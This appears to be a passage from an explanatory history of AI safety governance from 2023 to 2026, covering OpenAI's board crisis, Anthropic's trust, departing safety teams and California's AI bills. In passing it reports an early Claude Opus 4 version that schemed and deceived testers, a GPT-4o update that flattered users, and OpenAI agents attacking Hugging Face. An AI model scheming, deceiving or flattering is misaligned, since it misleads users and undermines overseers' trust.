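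Burnham repeated their conclusion to a parliamentary committee that day. He also announced that he would set up and chair a cabinet committee on AI, and that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He had already spoken to Amodei and Hassabis. Public concern about AI was already rising, and Burnham might have acted without the letter, but he cited it as his reason. The institute's influence on him is better documented than almost any other case of advocates shaping a head of government's position.

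Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the letter drew on three years of tests and on figures from the companies, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude did most of the work in 26 per cent of its research tasks in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The directors acknowledged as a weakness that much of this data consists of the developers' internal estimates. They also conceded that shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress.

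They also identified a problem with testing before release. Companies now use their strongest models internally for months before selling them, and may never sell some, so a model could do harm inside a company before any government tester had seen it.

The directors proposed standards for monitoring such models and for openness about automated research, with drafts to follow within weeks. Companies would be free to ignore the standards. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the handful of companies building the most powerful models, but it had still not introduced a bill when LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the delay. The measures Burnham announced in November 2026 did not include a bill either.

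## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and loses

Neither government institute can stop a company from releasing a model, but OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive who decided on releases. On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and the two directors with the closest ties to effective altruism lost their seats. This was the most direct test so far of whether legal power over an AI company gives safety advocates control of it.

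### The board and its powers

OpenAI raised money through a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit's board, on which investors had no seats. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped design this arrangement, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". A simple majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

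The six directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company. Helen Toner worked at Georgetown's CSET and had worked at Open Philanthropy, which had gained a board seat through its 2017 grant. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was a trustee of an effective altruist charity. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora and had no such ties. Sutskever feared advanced AI, but he was also a founder with a large stake in the company.

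Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, which made the dismissal possible. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

That majority was fragile. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude. Sutskever thought it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish this, and at one point supported removing her from the board. If a friend of Altman's had replaced her, his critics would have had only three of the six votes.

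### The reasons, then and under oath

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it but gave no examples. Journalists and OpenAI staff guessed at the reasons, and one story was that researchers had warned the board about a dangerous breakthrough. Fortune (2023) reported the day after the announcement that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had become interim chief executive.

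Witnesses in Musk's lawsuit gave a more ordinary explanation. Toner testified in May 2026 that Sutskever had approached her with serious concerns, and that a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor" led to the dismissal (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). In recorded testimony, Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

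Sutskever had made his case against Altman in a 52-page memo for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, after at least one of them asked him for screenshots. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Sutskever's answers under questioning made the memo look less reliable. Murati had supplied most or all of the screenshots, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people he named. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He believed Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. But he had never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly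 misreported, and when questioned he still didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and called the episode a set of misunderstandings, according to California Insider. Musk lost because he sued too late, so the court never ruled on Altman's honesty.

### The five days

On Friday 17 November the directors told Altman by video call that he was fired. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening.

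Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would contradict its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He told the lawyers that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these weren't such circumstances.

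Sutskever testified that the directors also considered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said Toner told the board about it on the Saturday or Sunday, but he didn't know which side had suggested it. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though Sutskever could not say what they were.

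On Sunday, after talks about Altman's return broke down, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions.

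The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman also accepted an outside investigation. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included the old board's departure and Nadella's approval of the new one.

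### Why the vote did not settle the matter

The directors gave way because they needed other people's cooperation and could not compel it. Nobody showed that the board had acted illegally, and no court reversed its decision.

Most employees held shares or similar rights, and they were about to sell some in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt. Some staff were surely loyal to Altman or afraid for their work, and the letter isn't enough to separate those motives from money. But the board had nothing comparable to offer them. Sutskever said he hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way, correcting a March 2025 Wall Street Journal account that he had expected them to cheer.

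Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave believable. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computers and held a licence to its technology. If the directors had refused to resign, largely the same people would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could have stopped them. Even a director willing to lose the company for the sake of safety would therefore have done little for safety by refusing. The proposed merger with Anthropic might have placed OpenAI's models under other safety advocates, but it would not have stopped the staff from leaving.

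The board also explained itself badly. It had a long memo and several people willing to describe what they had seen, yet it gave employees one vague sentence. The directors may have wanted to protect Murati, whose evidence filled the memo and who was running the company that weekend, but this did little good once she sided with the staff. Her attitude was complicated, though. When Altman texted her during those days to ask whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026).

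### Three readings of the defeat

The directors had enough power to set conditions on Altman's return. They got an investigation and kept him off the board for about four months, which were small gains but more than a powerless board would have got. Some people nonetheless concluded that safety advocates never had real power at OpenAI, because the staff and Microsoft controlled everything the company needed in order to work and a board that crossed them was bound to lose. Apart from the directors' gains, the five days fit this reading well.

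Others think the board had power and wasted it. Sutskever said the process was "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. The directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo, secured a successor who would stay loyal, and warned Microsoft. Each step would have made Altman more likely to find out, and he was good at winning such contests. A better-prepared board might well have kept more of the staff, but nobody can test that, and the share sale would still have been at stake.

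The remaining view is that the dispute was about candour and had little to do with safety. OpenAI's own summary of the outside investigation, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The sworn testimony mostly supports this view, but some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety checks. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that a release of GPT-4 in India was one of the warning signs for the board. McCauley testified that Altman was not open enough with the directors for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. The directors could not judge whether a release was safe if they learned of it from Twitter, so in practice the complaints about candour and safety overlapped.

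Concern about the chief executive's candour best explains why the board dismissed him, and the other two readings each explain part of why it lost. The dismissal lasted five days, and safety advocates then lost two of the board seats through which they had hoped to influence OpenAI.

### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. That December OpenAI proposed a structure that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. It abandoned the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states.

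The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation under an agreement it reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. It owned about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission. A foundation committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can stop the release of a model.

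On paper this resembles the 2023 arrangement, with the useful addition that state officials can now object if OpenAI breaks its commitments. Employees can't pressure those officials by threatening to resign. The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. When the agreement took effect, Altman and every other foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the foundation was supervising a company run largely by the same people.

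Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure hurts the company's planned stock market debut.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

While OpenAI's staff were signing their letter, Anthropic's investors and customers were asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. Anthropic had just created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as five people with no financial stake in the company who choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority.

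When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its rules provided for seven directors. The trust elects four of them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but it doesn't choose all four freely. The table uses the breakdown in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

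| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent |
| 3 | Other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes |

The founders are expected to control the nominating committee, and Daniela Amodei sits on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself. It would need four directors willing to dismiss him, but it can choose only three without the committee's consent.

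The trust has mostly chosen experienced executives, including Jay Kreps, who co-founded the data company Confluent; Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. After Kreps resigned on 22 May, Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, counted three directors on each side. He was unsure whom Anthropic had counted as the fourth appointee, but thought it was probably Daniela Amodei, one of the founders the trust was meant to check.

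Directors who have run large companies are less likely to repeat the mistakes OpenAI's board made in 2023, but also less likely to know when a safety team's technical warning justifies a fight with management. The trust has also lost two specialists in AI risk, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, who had left by 2024. Kingston found only three trustees in mid-2026, including Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair. Kingston thought they understood foreign policy and economic disruption better than loss of control, though Bernanke had endorsed a book in which Yudkowsky warns of extinction. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

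Shareholders can also overrule the trust. Fortune reports that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end it. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as letting the founders overrule it together with the employees, whose special votes are based almost entirely on shares they have pledged to charity. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told The Irish Times (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026) that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally alter how Anthropic is governed.

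There is no public case of the trust opposing Anthropic's management. According to Anthropic, the trust also advises the board and the company's leaders, so it may have changed their minds in private. Anthropic's managers are safety advocates too, so there may have been little to oppose. The trust would matter most if the founders wanted to release something that its directors thought dangerous.

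The listing better protected Anthropic from the kind of pressure Microsoft put on OpenAI. Google and Amazon hold shares without ordinary voting rights, and no outside investor can outvote the founders. But the same voting rules make the founders harder to restrain. Directors who dismissed Amodei would also face employees with valuable shares, and the company would still depend on Google and Amazon for computing power.

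## 2023–2024: Companies create safety teams, and OpenAI dissolves several

Ilya Sutskever's vote to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 also damaged the research team that Sutskever led at OpenAI. Most safety advocates inside AI companies work on teams like his, testing models and studying how to control future ones. They have no vote on company decisions, and they depend on executives to give them chips and listen to their concerns before a release.

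### Superalignment and the promised chips

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. It had four years to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over those four years.

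RLHF depends on people being able to judge a model's answers, and they won't be able to judge a superintelligence's. The team therefore planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and run it on a vast number of chips. Researchers would test their checking methods by deliberately training some models to misbehave and seeing whether the methods caught it. The whole plan needed a great deal of computing power.

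That December, Collin Burns and his colleagues published the team's best-known experiment, which tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger student, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples, then trained GPT-4 on the labels, mistakes included. GPT-4 outperformed its teacher. When the researchers encouraged it to trust its own confident answers over the teacher's, it performed on language tasks at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The result was promising, but the method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and the experiment didn't test a student that deliberately misleads its teacher.

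Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team said it never received anything close to the computing power it was promised, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI divided up its chips every quarter and teams could ask for more in between, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman, while another said it had existed from the start. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1 or 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

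OpenAI worded the promise so loosely that it is hard to say when the company broke it. If it had spread the 20 per cent evenly over four years, the team would have received 5 per cent of the July 2023 amount each year, which would have been only 1 per cent of OpenAI's total once that total had grown fivefold. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained whether most of the chips might come in the fourth year. OpenAI had also said that it expected other teams to contribute, so it could count their work too. Leike had no figure he could hold the company to, and OpenAI has not published one since.

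Sutskever took no part in running the team after November 2023. Kahn's sources thought that he was the only member with enough standing to win an argument about chips, so the failed dismissal deprived safety advocates of both their board seats and their protector inside the company. He resigned in mid-May 2024, and Leike left the same week. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

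Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wanted the company to put much more effort into preparing for its next models. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely, but his statement is hard to weigh because OpenAI was then making departing staff promise not to criticise it.

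### Exit agreements and the "right to warn" letter

The same week, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company or even admitting the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose the equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April, had refused to sign, although he said his equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

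Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity and bore Altman's signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. This reversal is unusually well documented, since the earlier policy exists in writing and nobody has offered another cause for the change. It took one employee willing to lose his money and a journalist with the documents. The agreements also gave people who left OpenAI before May 2024 a financial reason to keep quiet, so the public record of earlier dissent is probably incomplete.

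On 4 June, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six of them stayed anonymous. Bengio, Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. They asked companies to make four promises:

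- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts;
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline. None of the companies publicly accepted all four promises. The last was the hardest to accept because it would have let each employee decide when the other channels had failed. The letter made it harder for companies to defend agreements requiring silence as routine paperwork. That summer Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also forbidden criticism, and said it was removing those terms.

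### AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness

OpenAI broke up another team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned after more than six years. His AGI Readiness team had advised the company on whether it and the world could cope with the technology it was trying to build. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left partly because the company limited what he could publish. The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest joined other teams, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left soon afterwards, told colleagues that she no longer saw a place there for her kind of work.

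The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team mattered less than the team's name suggests. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026, moving its seven members elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Platformer describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, though Gizmodo took it for a successor to Superalignment. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026.

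The Preparedness team was closer to decisions about releases. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 to measure whether a model could give dangerous help with weapons or hacking, or act on its own in harmful ways. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, announced in April 2025 that he had become an intern on a team applying AI to health care.

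OpenAI then shared the team's work among several groups and set up a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, to judge risks. Sandhini Agarwal chaired it, and its leadership would rotate every year. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of Preparedness. He held the job for about five months, and no head of Preparedness lasted much more than nine. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company said that the people responsible for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks all reported to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts describe much the same arrangement and differ mostly on whether it still counts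 as a team.

### How many people left

The most often quoted count comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 employees had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August 2024. Those who left included Burns, Jeffrey Wu and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo thought people were giving up one by one, without coordinating.

Kokotajlo, a critic who had left OpenAI four months earlier, gave a rough estimate that depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. OpenAI has published no comparable number. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some of the people who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. His figure also excludes staff who make current models safer, although their methods overlap with AGI safety research. The named departures are better evidence than the total because anyone can check them, and they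 include most of the people who had led this work.

### Safety teams at other companies

Other developers organise the work differently, but senior executives at each one make the final decision to release a model. Few publish staff numbers, so the table gives what is public.

| Company | Size | Where safety staff sit | Who decides on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 25 on Superalignment in May 2024; no current total | Under a vice-president for research and safety since July 2026 | Executives, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can stop a release |
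| Google DeepMind | No total; its AGI safety team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and 37 per cent in the first part of 2024 | In a division under Anca Dragan, with DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg as sponsor | Executives, after review by internal councils |
| Anthropic | No total | In several research and safeguards teams, under a company that its founders control | Under its 2024 policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", both founders |
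| Meta | No total | In its superintelligence group; it split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 | Senior executives |
| xAI | Two or three people for much of 2025, according to the Washington Post | Inside a company that Elon Musk controls | Musk and his executives |

The size of a safety team depends partly on whether the chief executive wants one, and a chief executive who fears AI may still not want one. Musk paid for the first large round of safety grants in 2015, but his company, xAI, has had the smallest known safety team of the five. Three of its safety staff left around January 2026, while its chatbot, Grok, was producing sexualised images of real people. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, share their safety staff's fears.

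### What safety staff changed before a release

OpenAI's longest known delay of a release for safety came before it had a Preparedness team. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after spending more than six months making it safer. No rival had an equal model ready to release in the meantime, which would have cancelled out the safety benefit of waiting. OpenAI also used some of that time to make GPT-4 a better product, and part of the delay would have happened without the safety work.

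The Washington Post reported that OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risk into about a week to meet a May 2024 launch date, and sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It announced the model one day before Google's annual conference, and Leike resigned that week. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time for new models from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that this description wasn't very fair.

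Also in April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made it flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. Some of the company's expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Managers released it anyway because ordinary tests looked good and users in a trial liked it, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI published this account and promised to give such warnings more weight, which makes this the best-documented case of testers who were right and failed to stop a release. They were warning about flattery, though, and a company can withdraw a flattering chatbot more easily than it can undo the harm from a model that has already helped someone make a weapon.

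Safety staff did better in July 2025, when Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone would be able to download. OpenAI can't take such a model back once it is released. Researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. That April, OpenAI had stopped promising this kind of test for its ordinary models, as its former researcher Steven Adler pointed out. OpenAI released the downloadable model on 5 August, about three weeks late. Chinese companies had already published strong downloadable models, so the delay probably informed OpenAI more than it protected the public.

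Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the outside testing group Apollo Research found that an early version schemed and deceived people so often that Apollo advised against releasing it, even inside the company. By its own account, Anthropic kept training the model and released a later version that it judged much less deceptive. Anthropic made a larger concession in 2026, when the founders themselves decided to hold back Mythos for months.

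Safety staff sometimes couldn't ensure that a company published its tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. It had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing a safety report that called the tool a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its safety report, and xAI did the same with Grok 4 in July 2025.

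As of June 2026, no safety team is publicly known to have permanently stopped a frontier model. Companies have little reason to announce that they abandoned a model, so there may be cases outsiders don't know about. The known successes are delays of weeks or months and fixes to particular faults.

### Did the work end or move?

Some of the dissolved teams' work continued. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning and continued working on the same problems, including how weak supervisors can train strong models. Burns and Schulman followed him. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how chatbots should respond to users in mental distress, joined Leike's team in early 2026. Research also spreads through publication, so an alignment method that Anthropic finds may help OpenAI too. If advocates mainly wanted to get the research done, the move may have delayed it by only a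 few months, and the researchers may now have more chips.

Researchers who change companies cannot easily take their influence over releases with them. Anthropic's researchers have no say over what OpenAI ships, and OpenAI lost many of the people most willing to object. OpenAI began refusing the Superalignment team's requests for chips while the team was still intact, which suggests that its leaders had ranked the team's work below products before anyone resigned. The departures were a defeat for advocates who hoped to change OpenAI from inside. But the dissolved research teams had never had authority over releases, so advocates lost less formal power than the list of closed teams implies.

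Preparedness is the harder case because releases depend on evidence its staff produced. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in July 2026 that integrating safety with model development would give it an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This is reasonable, since testers who work beside engineers can catch problems while they are still easy to fix, and managers can easily ignore a separate team. But the vice-president in charge of safety, Mia Glaese, is now also responsible for research, so the same person must weigh safety warnings against the model's progress. OpenAI slowed down its next model that August, after the reorganisation, but outsiders can't tell which staff persuaded it to.

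### Where safety staff work in 2026

Stephen McAleese, a researcher who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, around 600 of them on technical problems. They work for large developers, government institutes, universities and non-profits. The 14 departures in Kokotajlo's count are a small number by comparison, but they came from a company that few outsiders can influence.

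Several former OpenAI staff set up their own organisations. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project forecasts when powerful AI will arrive. Brundage founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, saying it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This spared him pressure from customers, but he also added another competitor to the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI dismissed over an alleged leak, now runs an investment fund that bets on AI.

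OpenAI still has a large safety staff, and it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the British institute's fund for independent researchers. But its own teams have kept losing leaders. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Agarwal both left in July 2026. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Scandinaro stayed and now studies what could happen when AI systems improve themselves.

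## 2024–2026: Safety laws in US states and the European Union

OpenAI could refuse its safety researchers the computing power it had promised them because the promise had no legal force. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have made the largest developers' safety promises legally binding. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. California and New York then passed weaker laws, while the European Union (EU) had already agreed on stricter ones.

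### SB 1047 and its sponsors

In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and finding support for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns mainly on economic policy.

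Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 roughly agree about who wrote it. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to AI safety, credits the bill's three sponsors with much of its detail. Pirate Wires' hostile article *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* claims that the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, "drafted the bill in all but name", and adds that the center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Safety groups probably had more influence on SB 1047 than on any other major AI bill of the period.

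The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and follow it;
- be able to shut down the model and every copy they controlled;
- test the model before release and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests;
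- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

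The central dispute was whether a developer should be held responsible for what other people do with its model. Courts do not blame a manufacturer when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, but Anthropic (2024) argued in a letter to the Assembly that AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse. The argument is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download, since users can retrain them to stop refusing. SB 1047 partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but a developer could still be liable if its model materially helped someone cause a catastrophe.

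### Opposition and the August amendments

Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known AI researchers, opposed the bill, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, dismissed a list of its supporters as "EA just doing EA things", according to Fortune (2024). Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no big technology company had publicly supported the bill, and that all the main AI developers, including Anthropic, were lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were. This somewhat overstates the opposition, because a company can belong to a trade group without sharing all its positions.

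The trade group NetChoice (2024) complained in an open letter that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. OpenAI wanted the federal government to set the rules and warned that businesses might leave California, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, urged Newsom not to sign (Fortune, 2024). More than a hundred Hollywood stars supported the bill, as did Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk.

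Wiener made large concessions on 15 August, which Calvin, the Action Fund's lawyer, lists in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The state could now seek civil penalties from a developer only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. The amendments removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a smaller board would oversee an existing agency instead. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, as earlier drafts had required.

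Anthropic had proposed several of these changes. In a July letter, it declined to support the bill as it stood and asked Wiener to drop the new regulator, punish companies mainly after a catastrophe, and consider the quality of their protocols when doing so. The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked and that a state agency might require the wrong ones. On 21 August, Dario Amodei told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain (Anthropic (2024)).

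Anthropic, the best-funded company run by safety advocates, had therefore helped weaken a bill that other safety advocates had written. Amodei blamed the bill's supporters for making unnecessary enemies by ignoring its side effects until very late. Critics can reply that the concessions won little beyond Anthropic's lukewarm approval, since OpenAI still opposed the bill and several members of Congress wrote that it had "substantial problems" (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). Both chambers passed the bill at the end of August.

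### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) wrote in his veto letter of 29 September that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether companies used their models in risky settings or for trivial tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what models can do.

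Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same limit of 10^26 operations as the vetoed bill and puts its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His point about small models is reasonable, but it applies to SB 53 too, so it doesn't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The bills differ much more in what they require of companies. Industry objections to the vetoed bill's requirements are a likelier reason for the veto, although Newsom didn't give them as one.

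### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. One of the group's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow its advice. Encode Justice sponsored this bill too, with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a safety group.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws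 run from Georgetown's CSET, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

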